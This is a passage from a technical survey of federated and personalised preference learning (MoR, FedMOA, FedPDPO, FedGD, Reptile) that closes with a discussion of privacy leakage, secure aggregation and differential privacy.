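| Average of all clients' rewards | 62.7% | 61.1% |
| FedAvg | 69.7% | 62.7% |
| MoR with a fixed router | 68.4% | 62.8% |
| MoR without rescaled scores | 62.1% | 54.2% |
| MoR | 80.0% | 70.1% |

Only the full version of MoR improved on the original policy in the clients' own categories. Updating the router during training added 11.6 points here, although it had made little difference in February, when the score on medical images was 8.58 with updating and 8.52 with a fixed router. When the server's training questions differed from all the clients' data, a baseline that combined every client's rewards did slightly better than MoR.

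A multiple-choice question has one correct answer, so these clients differ in expertise rather than taste. Choosing the best judge for each question makes sense in that setting, but it doesn't help when two equally good judges want different answers.

### Reward weights that follow training progress

Wang, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *FedMOA*, adapt the weighted sum of rewards to federated training. Each client uses group relative policy optimisation with its own list of rewards, such as one for correct answers and others for the right format or tags. Models tend to learn the format quickly and improve their accuracy slowly. FedMOA therefore adjusts the weight $w_k$ of each reward during training:

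$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \lambda\, g_k^{(t)} \cdot g_k^{(t-1)}$$

Here $g_k^{(t)}$ is the gradient for reward $k$ at step $t$, measured at one layer of the network. A reward's weight rises when two successive gradients point the same way, because the model is still making steady progress on that reward, and falls when they point in opposite directions. Suppose accuracy and format both have weight 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.01, and the products of successive gradients are 4 for accuracy and −2 for format. The weights become 0.54 and 0.48, and subtracting 0.01 from each so that they sum to 1 gives 0.53 and 0.47.

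Clients send the server their models and the names and weights of their rewards. The server uses the names to group clients by task, such as maths or coding, and averages the models within each group. It gives more influence to clients with a lower weight on accuracy, on the theory that they have already learned most of what they can. For example, two clients with accuracy weights of 0.5 and 0.4 get 38% and 62% of the influence. The server then averages the groups' models, weighted by how much data each group holds, and sends the result to every client.

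A client can have a low weight on accuracy simply because it has more rewards. If a client's weights start out equal, accuracy has a weight of one half on a client with two rewards and one third on a client with three. Before any training, the client with three rewards would get 73% of the influence and the other 27%. The experiments with different rewards include both kinds of client.

The tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B and compared FedMOA with group relative policy optimisation inside plain FedAvg. When ten clients had the same kind of data but different extra rewards, FedMOA raised accuracy on GSM8K from 72.9% to 74.9%. When 15 clients were split between two sets of maths problems and one of coding problems, it barely changed accuracy on GSM8K, but raised it from 62.6% to 64.8% on the harder maths test and from 50.6% to 52.4% on the coding test, a difference of three problems out of 164. The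 server's weighting alone accounted for 1.4 of the 2.2 points gained on the harder maths test.

Wang and colleagues also report better personalisation, but the average accuracy of the clients' own copies rose in only four of nine comparisons and fell in four. The shared model beat that average every time, which makes sense because every client wanted correct answers and could learn from the others. Unlike the weights in DPA, which represent what a user wants, FedMOA's weights reflect how training is going. The method could help clients with different reward functions train together, but it wouldn't give the policy information about which users prefer short answers and which prefer long ones.

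### Private layers around a shared adapter

FedPDPO, by Zhu and colleagues, keeps the most on the client. All clients have the same frozen language model and train a common low-rank adapter. Each client also has three private components: a small second adapter, the output layer that produces word probabilities, and a reward head. In each round, a client first trains its private components with the shared adapter frozen. It then freezes those components, trains the shared adapter and sends only that adapter to the server, which averages the clients' adapters, weighting each by the amount of data its client has.

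The reward head adds a second opinion to DPO. The loss uses the combined margin

$$\Delta = \Delta_{\mathrm{DPO}} + w_r\, s\, \Delta_{\mathrm{head}}$$

where $\Delta_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is the usual DPO margin before it is multiplied by $\beta$, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{head}}$ is the difference between the reward head's scores for the two responses. The factor $s$ brings the two margins to a similar scale, and $w_r$ rises from 0.5 to 1.5 during training. The tests count only whether the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability, so the head affects the results through training alone.

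This arrangement suits opposite preferences well. In the toy model with Anna and Ben, suppose the shared parameter $w$ measures how detailed a response is, and each client multiplies it by a private number, 1 for Anna and −1 for Ben. Anna's preference for detail and Ben's preference for brevity then both increase $w$. After two steps, both clients return 0.88, so the server's average is also 0.88, compared with 0.44 under plain FedAvg, and the model ranks all 40 pairs correctly. The private numbers must have the right signs first, which is a good reason to train the private parts before the shared adapter.

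The experiments don't test this case. Zhu and colleagues split a set of film reviews by how large the reward difference was between the two responses, so some clients had easy pairs and others hard ones, but all preferred positive reviews. They split a set of coding problems by programming language, and all of those clients preferred secure code. In a third test, three clients each held a different dataset. With DistilGPT2, a language model with 82 million parameters, accuracy was:

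| Method | Reviews, 10 clients | Code, 11 clients | Three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with DPO | 76.5% | 84.1% | 68.3% |
| Best other personalised method | 80.4% | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| FedPDPO | 85.2% | 92.8% | 73.4% |

FedPDPO's accuracy on the reviews fell to 81.9% without the reward head and to 82.4% without the private adapter. The best other methods in the table also use private layers, so keeping layers private seems to account alone for a fair part of the gain over FedAvg. FedPDPO also led with TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, averaging 76.6% on the three datasets compared with 74.2% for the best alternative.

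Each DistilGPT2 client trains about 39 million parameters and shares only 0.3 million of them. Zhu and colleagues did not include a client that trains alone for comparison, so it is unclear how much clients that share so little gained from each other. A new client would also have to train its private parts on its own preference pairs, whereas FedVPA-GP can infer a latent vector without retraining.

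In October 2026, *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) reversed the split by having clients share the whole base model and keep their low-rank adapters private. Jiang and Sarkar point out that Zhu and colleagues gave no bound on how much personalisation helps training converge, and they provide one for their own method. The error bound for federated DPO contains a term, $\kappa^2$, that measures how far clients' gradients differ from the average. Jiang and Sarkar replace it with the difference that remains after each private adapter has accounted for as much as it can, and add a penalty for adapters that haven't finished training. Their bound is therefore better only if the adapters reduce the difference term by more than the penalty adds.

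Jiang and Sarkar tested the method on DistilGPT2 with five clients, each with 120 pairs. The measured gradient differences fell by 85% to 90% over training, though they acknowledge that part of this fall reflects ordinary training progress. Average accuracy reached about 80%, similar to federated DPO without private adapters. They measured accuracy on the pairs the clients had trained on, so the result doesn't show whether the private adapters would predict a client's next choice.

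## One shared starting model or one model per group (August 2026)

FedBiscuit trains a separate selector for each group of similar clients, so that users who want opposite answers can have different models. In August 2026, Kim and colleagues tested whether grouping also helps local adaptation, the final fine-tuning on each client's own pairs. They found that clients with opposite tastes could do better starting from one shared FedAvg model than from a model trained for their own group, even though the shared model was no better than chance before the clients adapted it.

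### Forty clients and two questions of style

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two answers to each of about 52,000 prompts. For half the prompts, one answer was at elementary level and the other at doctoral level. For the other half, one answer was humorous and the other was not. They then simulated 40 clients in four groups of ten, each with 650 pairs of either kind:

| Group | Preferred level | Preferred tone |
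|---|---|---|
| G1 | Elementary | Humorous |
| G2 | Elementary | Serious |
| G3 | Doctoral | Humorous |
| G4 | Doctoral | Serious |

Each client trained on 1,200 pairs and kept 50 for validation and 50 for testing. The reward model was FedBiscuit's selector, built on the small language model Qwen2-0.5B with a low-rank adapter. The researchers treated its scores for "A" and "B" as the two rewards. FedAvg ran for 200 rounds, with five clients per round each taking 30 local steps.

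They compared the resulting model with two centralised starting points. The pooled model was trained on everyone's pairs without information about who had labelled them. The four known-group models were each trained on the pairs from one true group.

| Starting model | Accuracy before adaptation | After ten local steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Known-group | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| FedAvg | 50.4% | 93.5% |

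The design guarantees the two scores near 50%, so they don't measure the quality of the models. G2 and G3 disagree about every pair, and so do G1 and G4. A model that ignores who is asking therefore loses as much accuracy with one group as it gains with the opposite one. The FedAvg model was right about 20% of the time for G2 and 80% for G3, so it favoured doctoral and humorous answers. Ten steps later, its accuracy was above 90% for every group.

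Ten steps take little computing time, but at the training batch size of 16 they use 160 preference pairs. The methods that infer a user's vector or weights often need only about ten answers. All 40 clients could take part in the federated rounds, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the shared model suits a new client.

### Opposite choices cancel, shared features remain

To predict which of two responses a user will choose, a model must detect how the responses differ and learn which side of that difference the user prefers. Kim and colleagues argue that clients with opposite tastes train the shared model to detect the same difference, but their preferences cancel out when averaged.

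A toy model with two parameters shows how this can happen. Let $a$ measure how strongly the model detects detail and $b$ its preference for or against detail, so that a detailed response scores $ab$ and a brief one scores 0. Anna always chooses the detailed response and Ben the brief one, and this time they have the same number of pairs. Each takes two gradient steps with a learning rate of 1.

| | $a$ (detection) | $b$ (direction) |
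|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 0 |
| Anna after one step | 1 | 0.50 |
| Anna after two steps | 1.19 | 0.88 |
| Ben after two steps | 1.19 | −0.88 |
| Server's average | 1.19 | 0 |

The averaged model has no preference but detects detail better than before. A second round raises $a$ to 1.39. If Ben then takes one step on his own, the model gives his choices a probability of 72%, compared with 62% if he had started from the original model.

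If Anna and Ben each take only one local step, they change $b$ but not $a$, and averaging their models gives back the starting point. Pooled training also stays there, because each step follows the average of their gradients, which is zero.

Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *FedAvg with Fine Tuning*, proved a general version for linear regression. They assume that the correct weights for client $i$ are

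$$\beta_i = B\,w_i$$

where the matrix $B$ holds a few features that all clients share and $w_i$ is personal. With at least two local steps, FedAvg approaches the shared features exponentially fast, while with one step it fails to learn them. The proof requires the clients' $w_i$ to vary around their average in every direction, so the disagreement itself is what makes the features learnable. It also assumes squared error and exact gradients, as if every client had unlimited data. This makes the explanation plausible for a language model without proving it. Collins and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image network. When they fine-tuned it on new images, its early layers changed much less if it had been trained with several local steps than with one.

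The margins in the style experiment fit this account. The FedAvg model's margin averaged 2.4 on test pairs it got right and −2.3 on those it got wrong, so a client needed only a small shift in margin to reverse a wrong prediction. The pooled model's margins averaged 16.0 and −15.8.

Those large margins also expose a problem with the pooled baseline. When users are evenly split, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a margin of zero, where it is 0.69. A model that gets half its test pairs wrong by nearly 16 points has a loss of about 8. The pooled model had probably memorised its training labels. This was easy because each prompt apparently went to only one client, so no pair appeared with contradictory labels. In an earlier version of the study, the pooled batches were five times as large as a client's, to match the five clients in each round. At that size, 200 rounds amount to ten passes over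 the 48,000 training pairs. Stopping sooner would have kept the margins smaller, but judging by the toy model, pooled training might still not have learned the useful features.

### Gradient quotient and headroom

Kim and colleagues use two measures to explain why some starting models adapt faster. The gradient quotient measures how much a client's gradient changes after one step. For a layer with $n$ trainable parameters, it is

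$$\mathrm{GQ} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{g_i(\theta-\eta g)}{g_i(\theta)}-1\right|$$

where $g_i(\theta)$ is the gradient for parameter $i$ and $\eta$ is the step size. A gradient that goes from 2.0 to 1.8 contributes 0.1, and one that reverses from 2.0 to −0.3 contributes 1.15. When the quotient is low, successive steps point in similar directions and add up.

Headroom is the predicted change in the margin $m$ of one test pair when the client takes a step on its training pairs:

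$$H = -\eta\,\big\langle \nabla m,\; g \big\rangle$$

If each step adds 0.4 to a pair's margin, correcting a margin of −2.3 takes six steps, while correcting a margin of −27 would take 68.

| Starting model | Gradient quotient | Wrong pairs with positive headroom | Wrong pairs corrected in ten steps | Right pairs still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.14 | 62.0% | 21.5% | 82.3% |
| Known-group | 0.86 | 59.5% | 25.8% | 97.3% |
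| FedAvg | 0.10 | 96.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |

The known-group models look worse here than they are. They were wrong about only 8% of pairs, and those were probably the hardest ones. Their gradients were also small because they had nearly finished learning, and dividing by a small gradient inflates the ratio.

The proposed link between small margins and a low quotient is also doubtful. The logistic loss curves most at the decision boundary, where the margin is zero, yet Kim and colleagues write that the gradient changes slowly near it. The second derivative of the loss is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.08 at 2.34 and practically zero at 16, so something else in the network must keep the quotient low. The distance to the boundary is a simpler explanation for the fast adaptation, and the researchers ran no experiment that changed the quotient without changing the margins.

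### When one side outnumbers the other

In the next test, the four groups had 15, 15, 5 and 5 clients, so thirty clients preferred elementary answers and ten preferred doctoral ones, while humour remained evenly split. After 200 rounds, FedAvg scored 61.8% both before adaptation and after ten adaptation steps. A model that doesn't distinguish between users can score at most 62.5%, by being right about level 75% of the time and about humour 50% of the time. The shared model had therefore learned the majority preference on level almost completely. Its margin on wrong pairs averaged −27.0. Although 96.7% of these pairs had positive headroom, ten steps corrected only 2.1% of them.

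Kim and colleagues then changed only how the server picked clients. Each round included one client from every group and a fifth client chosen at random. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 92.4% over ten steps.

This remedy requires the server to know the groups. Their method, FedGD (federated learning with group debiasing), first discovers them:

1. The server creates several models, called experts, and assigns clients to them at random.
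2. In each round, it picks clients so that every current group is equally represented, whatever its size. Each client trains its group's expert on its own pairs.
3. The server averages all the versions of an expert returned since the last sorting, and moves the expert 60% of the way towards that average.
4. Every 20 rounds, each client joins the expert with the lowest loss on its validation pairs. The server then resets all the experts to a common reference model, so that none keeps what it learned from former members.
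5. Halfway through training, the server fixes the groups and discards the experts. It trains a new reward model from scratch, again picking clients evenly, and gives every group in a round the same weight.
6. Each client adapts the finished model to its own pairs.

With four experts, FedGD recovered the four groups exactly. The assignments settled by round 100 with uneven groups and by round 140 with even ones. The sorting was fairly easy because the simulated clients differed in only two clear ways. With even groups, continuing from the reference model in step 5 gave 88.0% after ten steps, compared with 94.6% for a new model.

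FedGD uses half its rounds to find the groups, so the fair comparison is with FedAvg run for the full 400 rounds. Each cell below gives accuracy after 10 local steps, followed by accuracy after 80.

| Method | Even groups | Uneven groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 50.0% / 58.1% | 51.3% / 58.7% |
| Pooled | 53.7% / 55.4% | 56.9% / 62.6% |
| Known-group | 92.2% / 91.6% | 91.7% / 91.6% |
| FedAvg | 92.5% / 94.7% | 90.6% / 93.8% |
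| FedBiscuit | 66.9% / 71.5% | 77.9% / 80.8% |
| Soft grouping | 62.4% / 71.3% | 76.0% / 86.2% |
| FedGD | 94.6% / 94.3% | 92.4% / 93.8% |

Doubling the rounds raised plain FedAvg from 61.8% to 90.6% when groups were uneven. FedGD still leads by 1.8 points after ten steps, but has no lead after 80. Kim and colleagues conclude that imbalance slows federated training but doesn't prevent it from finding a good starting point. This agrees with Collins and colleagues' theory, since a 30 to 10 split still leaves plenty of variation between clients. FedVPA-GP's win rates also fell only slightly when its groups were uneven.

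### Is imbalance the whole explanation?

Two results suggest that the size of the majority was not the only problem. After 200 rounds, the FedAvg model was right 98% of the time for G1 and about 10% for G4. Half of G1's pairs concern humour, so the model must have chosen the humorous answer almost every time. But equal numbers of clients wanted humorous and serious answers, so a majority could not have caused this.

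The other result comes from a test with three experts instead of four, in which FedGD put G1 and G2 in separate groups and merged G3 with G4. Giving these three groups equal weight leaves clients who prefer elementary answers with two thirds of the influence, not much less than the three quarters they have under plain FedAvg. Even so, accuracy after ten steps was 92.8%, slightly above the 92.4% with four experts.

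Random selection of clients may explain both. If the server draws five clients at random from 40 who are evenly split, about a third of the rounds include at least four from the same side. If the split is 30 to 10, nearly two thirds of the rounds include at least four from the majority. A few lopsided rounds at the end of training could leave the model with a strong preference on either question. FedGD draws from every group in turn and so avoids most such rounds. Using more clients per round, or averaging the last few shared models, might give much of the same benefit without grouping. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because each result comes from a single training run.

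FedGD seems insensitive to the number of experts. With two, it sorted clients by preferred level and reached 91.0% accuracy after ten steps. FedBiscuit was much more sensitive to the number of selectors. Its accuracy after 80 steps rose from 73.5% with two selectors to 80.8% with four.

FedBiscuit's low scores are weak evidence about grouping in general, because its update rule changes each selector only slightly. Here, the 380 rounds after the warm-up add up to about 12 full FedAvg updates for each selector.

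Kim's dissertation, approved in December 2025, contains an earlier version of the study with a fairer test of grouping. It includes known-group models trained with FedAvg, so the shared and separate models use the same algorithm, and each client does about the same amount of training in either case. On the synthetic data, the separate models started ahead, but the shared one overtook them after a little local fine-tuning. This is good evidence that clients can benefit from training done by clients with opposite tastes.

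The dissertation also seems to contradict the later paper, since Kim found that one shared model remained best when the groups were uneven. The two experiments made the groups uneven in different ways:

| Version | G1 / G2 / G3 / G4 | Elementary : doctoral | Humorous : serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissertation | 5 / 15 / 15 / 5 | 20 : 20 | 20 : 20 |
| August 2026 paper | 15 / 15 / 5 / 5 | 30 : 10 | 20 : 20 |

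In the dissertation, each question still split the clients evenly, so their opposite choices could cancel out. Unequal groups are not necessarily a problem if the preferences within them balance overall.

### Thirty-four Reddit annotators

Kim and colleagues also used real choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They selected 34 annotators who had each judged at least 100 pairs, with 144,502 pairs in total. Adaptation took longer here, so the table shows accuracy after 240 local steps.

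| Method | Before adaptation | After 240 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 51.2% | 54.6% |
| Pooled | 58.1% | 61.0% |
| FedAvg | 60.8% | 63.0% |
| FedBiscuit | 59.1% | 57.1% |
| Soft grouping | 60.9% | 57.0% |
| FedGD | 60.6% | 64.4% |

The shared models began well above chance because these annotators, who followed common standards, agreed on much more than the simulated clients did. Adapting the FedAvg model gained only 2.2 points, compared with 43 on the synthetic data.

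With 50 test pairs per annotator, each percentage rests on 1,700 judgments. The standard error of FedGD's score is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.644 \times 0.356}{1700}} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2 percentage points. FedGD beat FedAvg by 1.4 points, which is 24 pairs. If the two methods had been tested on separate pairs, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points. Using the same pairs for both makes the comparison more precise, but the lead would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the two models disagreed about no more than 150 of the 1,700 pairs. Two models that are each wrong more than a third of the time could easily disagree more often than that.

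The lead over the pooled model is 58 pairs, or about two standard errors. The lead over FedBiscuit is 125 pairs, more than four standard errors, and is unlikely to be due to chance in the test sample. These calculations leave out variation between training runs, which can't be estimated from one run per method.

Under FedGD, the standard deviation of accuracy across annotators was 6.8 points. Testing each person on 50 pairs would produce the same spread by chance, even if the model were equally accurate for everyone. The results therefore can't show which annotators gained or lost from the method.

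On the synthetic data, 40 clients supplied 2,000 test pairs, giving a standard error of about 0.6 points. After ten adaptation steps, FedAvg led the known-group models by 2.0 points in the 200-round experiment but only 0.3 in the 400-round one. After 80 steps in the 400-round experiment, it led by 3.1 points, nearly four standard errors. The evidence that a shared starting model can beat separate ones is therefore stronger for longer adaptation than for the ten steps that Kim and colleagues emphasise.

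They repeated the Reddit test with two larger models. Each cell gives accuracy before adaptation and after 240 steps.

| Method | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 49.6% / 61.1% | 58.5% / 67.7% |
| Pooled | 63.7% / 64.5% | 64.7% / 66.4% |
| FedAvg | 67.9% / 68.5% | 71.3% / 71.5% |
| FedGD | 68.7% / 70.3% | 70.3% / 72.4% |

FedGD led FedAvg again, by 30 pairs with Qwen and 15 with Gemma. FedGD's lead in all three comparisons is mildly encouraging, but they all use the same 34 people.

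The pooled scores are harder to explain. Before adaptation, the pooled and FedAvg models are both meant to fit the same labels, and neither is personalised. Yet with Gemma, the pooled model was 6.6 points less accurate than the FedAvg model. Even after adaptation, it did worse than models each trained on only one annotator's pairs. Since the annotators largely agreed, data from the other 33 should have helped. As on the synthetic data, the pooled model may have overfitted, and averaging several clients' copies in every round may have prevented this in FedAvg. Better training settings for the pooled model could narrow the gap.

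### The same training on a server

FedAvg differs from the pooled model in two ways, so comparing them does not separate the two effects. FedAvg leaves the data with the clients, and it trains on one user at a time before averaging. A server that holds all the data can also train on one user at a time and then average.

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, introduced a method of this kind called Reptile. It is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks. Reptile copies the current parameters $\phi$, trains the copy on one task for $k$ steps to get $\tilde\phi$, and moves the original towards the result:

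$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \varepsilon\,(\tilde\phi - \phi)$$

A batch version does this for several tasks and averages the changes. If each task is a user and $\varepsilon = 1$, the new parameters are the average of the users' copies. Jiang, Konečný and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Federated Learning Personalization via Model Agnostic Meta Learning*, point out that Reptile and FedAvg are the same algorithm when all clients have equal amounts of data. The 40 synthetic clients have equal amounts of data.

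Nichol and colleagues also worked out what the extra local steps contribute. For a small learning rate $\alpha$, the average change in the parameters is approximately proportional to

$$-\,k\,\nabla \bar{\mathcal{L}} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{4}\,k(k-1)\,\alpha\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[g \cdot g'\big]$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is the average loss over all users, and $g$ and $g'$ are gradients on two batches from the same user. The first term is ordinary pooled training. The second makes the two gradients more alike, so that learning from some of a user's pairs helps to predict the others. It is zero when $k = 1$, and its relative weight grows with the number of steps and the learning rate.

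If this is why FedAvg adapts well, its advantage should disappear with one local step and shrink with a lower learning rate. Experiments support both predictions. Kim and colleagues found that FedAvg's lead over pooled training grew as they increased local steps from 1 to 30, and mostly vanished when they cut the learning rate tenfold. In the dissertation, Kim reports that FedAvg and pooled training performed similarly with one local step and equal computation. The data stay with the clients even with one local step, so the benefit comes from taking several steps per user rather than from keeping the data there.

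Nichol and colleagues' example closely resembles the style experiment. Each task is to predict a sine wave with a random height and phase. The average of all such waves is zero everywhere, so a jointly trained network learns to predict zero, which is useless. A network trained with Reptile also predicts roughly zero at first, but after 32 steps on ten points from a new wave, it reproduces the whole curve well.

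Jiang and colleagues found the same trade-off in handwritten character recognition, testing on 900 writers who had not taken part in training. A FedAvg model scored 74.4% before adaptation and 88.4% after it. Further training with one local step, which is close to pooled training, raised the score before adaptation to 83.2% but lowered the score after it to 87.6%. Models trained on pooled data were also harder to personalise, even when they started with similar accuracy. Personalisation made little difference when the task was to predict the next character in lines from Shakespeare's plays, probably because the clients' data were too similar.

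A company that holds preference pairs linked to users could run FedGD entirely on its own server. It would copy the model, train each copy on one user's pairs and average the results. With the same random choices, it would get the same model as the federated version. It could also include every user in every round, which is rarely practical with phones. Cai and colleagues' Meta Reward Modeling already learns a starting point from centrally held labels in a similar way.

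Kim and colleagues did not compare FedGD with that method or any other personalised centralised method, such as variational preference learning or MiCRo. They object that such methods need central access to the data, but the pooled model has the same access and discards the most useful part, the record of who gave each label. Even adding a user identifier to the pooled model's prompt would have made it a more informative baseline, because two clients with opposite tastes would no longer look like one inconsistent person.

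The equivalence with Reptile also means that a company could personalise reward models this way with federated training, leaving the pairs with the users, and lose no accuracy as long as the clients could carry out the same steps.

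## What federated training still reveals, and what it costs

The server may still be able to infer a user's preferences when the preference pairs stay on the user's device. In the toy model with one parameter, Anna returns 0.88 and Ben returns −0.88, and the signs alone show that Anna prefers detailed answers and Ben prefers brief ones. A real update has millions of parameters and is harder to interpret, but several federated designs also give the server simpler clues about users' preferences.

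### What the server and other clients receive

| System | Server receives from each client | Other clients receive |
|---|---|---|
| Federated DPO, FedRLHF | A policy or its adapter | The shared policy |
| FedBiscuit | A selector, and losses on all the selectors | Every group's selector |
| FedVPA-GP | A selector and encoder, the mean and variance of the latent vectors, and the number of pairs | The shared networks, and those means and variances |
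| MoR (February) | A whole reward model, a router, and embeddings of some inputs | Every client's reward model |
| MoR (May) | A router, and scores for the server's answers | The shared router |
| FedMOA | A policy, and the names and weights of the rewards | The shared policy |
| FedPDPO | A low-rank adapter | The shared adapter |
| FedGD | A reward model, and the choice of expert | Every expert, then the shared reward model |

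FedVPA-GP sends the most direct summary of a user's tastes. The 32 means and 32 variances take up only 256 bytes. The clients that receive them in the next round already have the selector, so they could enter another user's vector into it and predict that user's choices, to the extent that the vector captures them. Each vector must also carry a stable label, though not necessarily a name, because each client learns a lasting weight for every other client. With 100 clients and ten taking part in each round, a client would receive the vectors of nearly 40 others over the 50 rounds that Koo and colleagues ran.

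A dishonest server could learn a user's preferences from the losses that FedBiscuit collects by choosing selectors designed to reveal them. Suppose one selector always gives the longer response a probability of 0.9 and another always gives it 0.1. If a client reports losses of 0.54 and 1.86, the server can infer that the user chose the longer response in 80% of the validation pairs. The same method would work with a selector that gives higher probability to responses expressing one political view.

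Lu and colleagues warn that one client could use exchanged parameters to reconstruct another's data, yet the February version of MoR sends every client's reward model to all the others. Anyone with a copy can use it to score answers and learn what that client prefers. In the May version, the server's operator chooses the answers that clients score and can still probe their preferences that way.

FedPDPO offers some protection because its private layers can hold Anna's and Ben's opposite preferences while both users return the same update. The shared adapter could still reveal something about the text it was trained on.

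### Recovering text from an update

Two recent studies found that even a small adapter can carry enough information to expose a user's text. In *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026), a dishonest server sends clients a tampered language model and tampered LoRA adapters, designed so that the clients' updates carry their training text. With texts of 16 tokens, the server recovered the text almost exactly for three of four models, and slightly less well for the fourth. When a client trained on eight texts at once, the server recovered at least 97.8% of the tokens. With 64 texts, it recovered 42% to 52%.

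Lowering the adapter's rank did not solve the problem, because the server could combine updates from several layers. The tampering ruins the model's accuracy, which a careful user might notice, but the attack needs only one round and phones usually train in the background.

In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) test an attack by a server that follows the rules but studies what it receives. They recovered short sentences almost perfectly from batches of up to 128 with Qwen2.5-7B, but with GPT-2 Large the attack failed on two of three datasets once a batch held 64 sentences. The attack relies on an adapter placed directly after the model's word embeddings, and it would not work directly on LoRA, the different kind of adapter that most of the federated preference systems use.

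Neither study used preference pairs. A pair contains a prompt and two responses, often hundreds of tokens in all, and a FedGD client trains for 30 steps, with 16 pairs per step, before it returns an update. Recovering exact text from such an update is probably much harder, unless a dishonest server can also shorten the local training. Still, given the two studies' results, it is unsafe to treat an adapter as anonymous.

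Some defences change what clients send. *AEGIS* (2026) freezes a model's attention layers to remove one source of leakage, with little loss of quality. This is not enough by itself, because the attack by Chen and colleagues works even with those layers frozen. *SHE-LoRA* (2025) encrypts the most important adapter parameters with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

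### Secure aggregation

FedAvg needs only the weighted sum of the clients' updates. Secure aggregation gives the server that sum and hides the individual updates. Suppose a third client, Cleo, joins Anna and Ben and has an update of 0.50. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts:

| Client | True update | Shared with Anna | Shared with Ben | Shared with Cleo | Sent to the server |
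|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.88 | – | +5.10 | −2.30 | 3.68 |
| Ben | −0.88 | −5.10 | – | +1.70 | −4.28 |
| Cleo | 0.50 | +2.30 | −1.70 | – | 1.10 |

The last column adds up to 0.50, the same as the true updates. Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap round at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so that a masked value looks completely random. This requires clients to round their updates, but *DisAgg* (2026) found that the effect on accuracy is negligible if the limit is about four billion or more.

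If Ben's phone disconnects after Anna and Cleo have sent their numbers, the masks no longer cancel. Devices therefore share backup information in advance so the others can help remove the leftover masks. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the standard protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the devices and less than doubles communication. It remains secure even if an attacker controls a third of the devices and sees everything on the server.

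*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) illustrates the guarantee with text messages, where the server may learn that at least one user typed a certain word, but not which user. For preferences, even this can reveal too much. If all the clients in a round prefer brief answers, the sum reveals that preference for each of them. Comparing rounds can also expose one client. Suppose the updates from Anna, Ben and Cleo add up to 0.50 in one round. If Cleo is absent from the next round, and Anna and Ben send the same updates as before, which add up to 0, then Cleo's update was 0.50. Real updates change between rounds, which makes this harder, but *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) studies how a server might still infer one client's characteristics.

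### Noise on the updates

Noise can limit what even the sum reveals, in the sense of differential privacy. Each client first shrinks its update, if necessary, to a length of at most 1. Suppose that hiding any one client then takes noise with a standard deviation of 1 on every parameter of the sum. The accuracy cost depends on who adds it. With 100 clients:

- If a trusted server adds the noise, the average update has noise of 0.01 per parameter.
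- If the clients don't trust the server and use no secure aggregation, each must add the full amount, and the average has noise of 0.1.
- With secure aggregation, each client can add a tenth of the full amount, because only the sum becomes visible. The average has noise of 0.01 again.

Combining noise with secure aggregation is therefore much better than using noise alone, but the number of clients matters even more. With five clients per round, as in FedGD, the noise in the average would be 0.2 per parameter. Over the 4.2 million parameters of the federated DPO adapter, the noise vector would have a length of about 410, while the average update has a length of at most 1. With 1,000 clients per round, the noise vector's length would be about 2. Noise partly averages out over many rounds, but strong protection looks impractical at the scale of the published experiments.

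Chen and colleagues tested noise as a defence in adapter training. A noise level of 0.01 left the model usable but did not hinder their attack. Levels somewhere between 1 and 2 stopped it almost completely (the reported figures are inconsistent), but also made the model unusable. The server added the noise after combining the updates, so the noise could not protect clients from the server itself. Deleting the smallest entries of each update was less effective, as the attack still succeeded 60% to 65% of the time with 90% of entries deleted.

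A latent vector has far fewer entries than an adapter, so noise would distort it less. But clients in FedVPA-GP send the vector repeatedly. Suppose the vectors of two equally common groups are centred 7 units apart, and each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to every entry. The server could identify a client's group from one report about 76% of the time. Each client in the ten-client experiment reports about 25 times, and if the server averaged 25 reports of the same vector, it could identify the group almost every time. Noise strong enough to prevent this would also stop the server from sorting the clients correctly.

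The published procedures for FedVPA-GP and FedGD include neither secure aggregation nor noise. Lu and colleagues assume that the server is honest in the February version of MoR, and Wu and colleagues have the server collect each client's selector. These systems are private only in that the raw pairs stay on the device.

### Grouping clients without seeing them

Federated DPO, FedBis, FedRLHF and FedPDPO could add secure aggregation without changing their training, because they need only a weighted average of the clients' models. MoR also needs only this average when it trains its router, but it needs more than that when it collects reward models or scores.

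Methods that group or compare clients are harder to protect. FedVPA-GP could hide the networks in a sum, but the server needs each client's vector to form groups, and other clients need it for their prior. FedBiscuit and the first half of FedGD need a separate sum for every group. With five clients and four groups, most groups have only one client in a round, and the sum is then just that client's update. Dropouts can also leave a larger group with only one client. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) reports this weakness in protocols that group clients by the precision of their updates, where certain patterns of dropout expose part of one remaining client's update.

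The second half of FedGD is easier to adapt. Each client could multiply its update by its group's weight before masking it, so that a single sum over all groups gives the right average. The server would still need to know each client's group to pick clients evenly.

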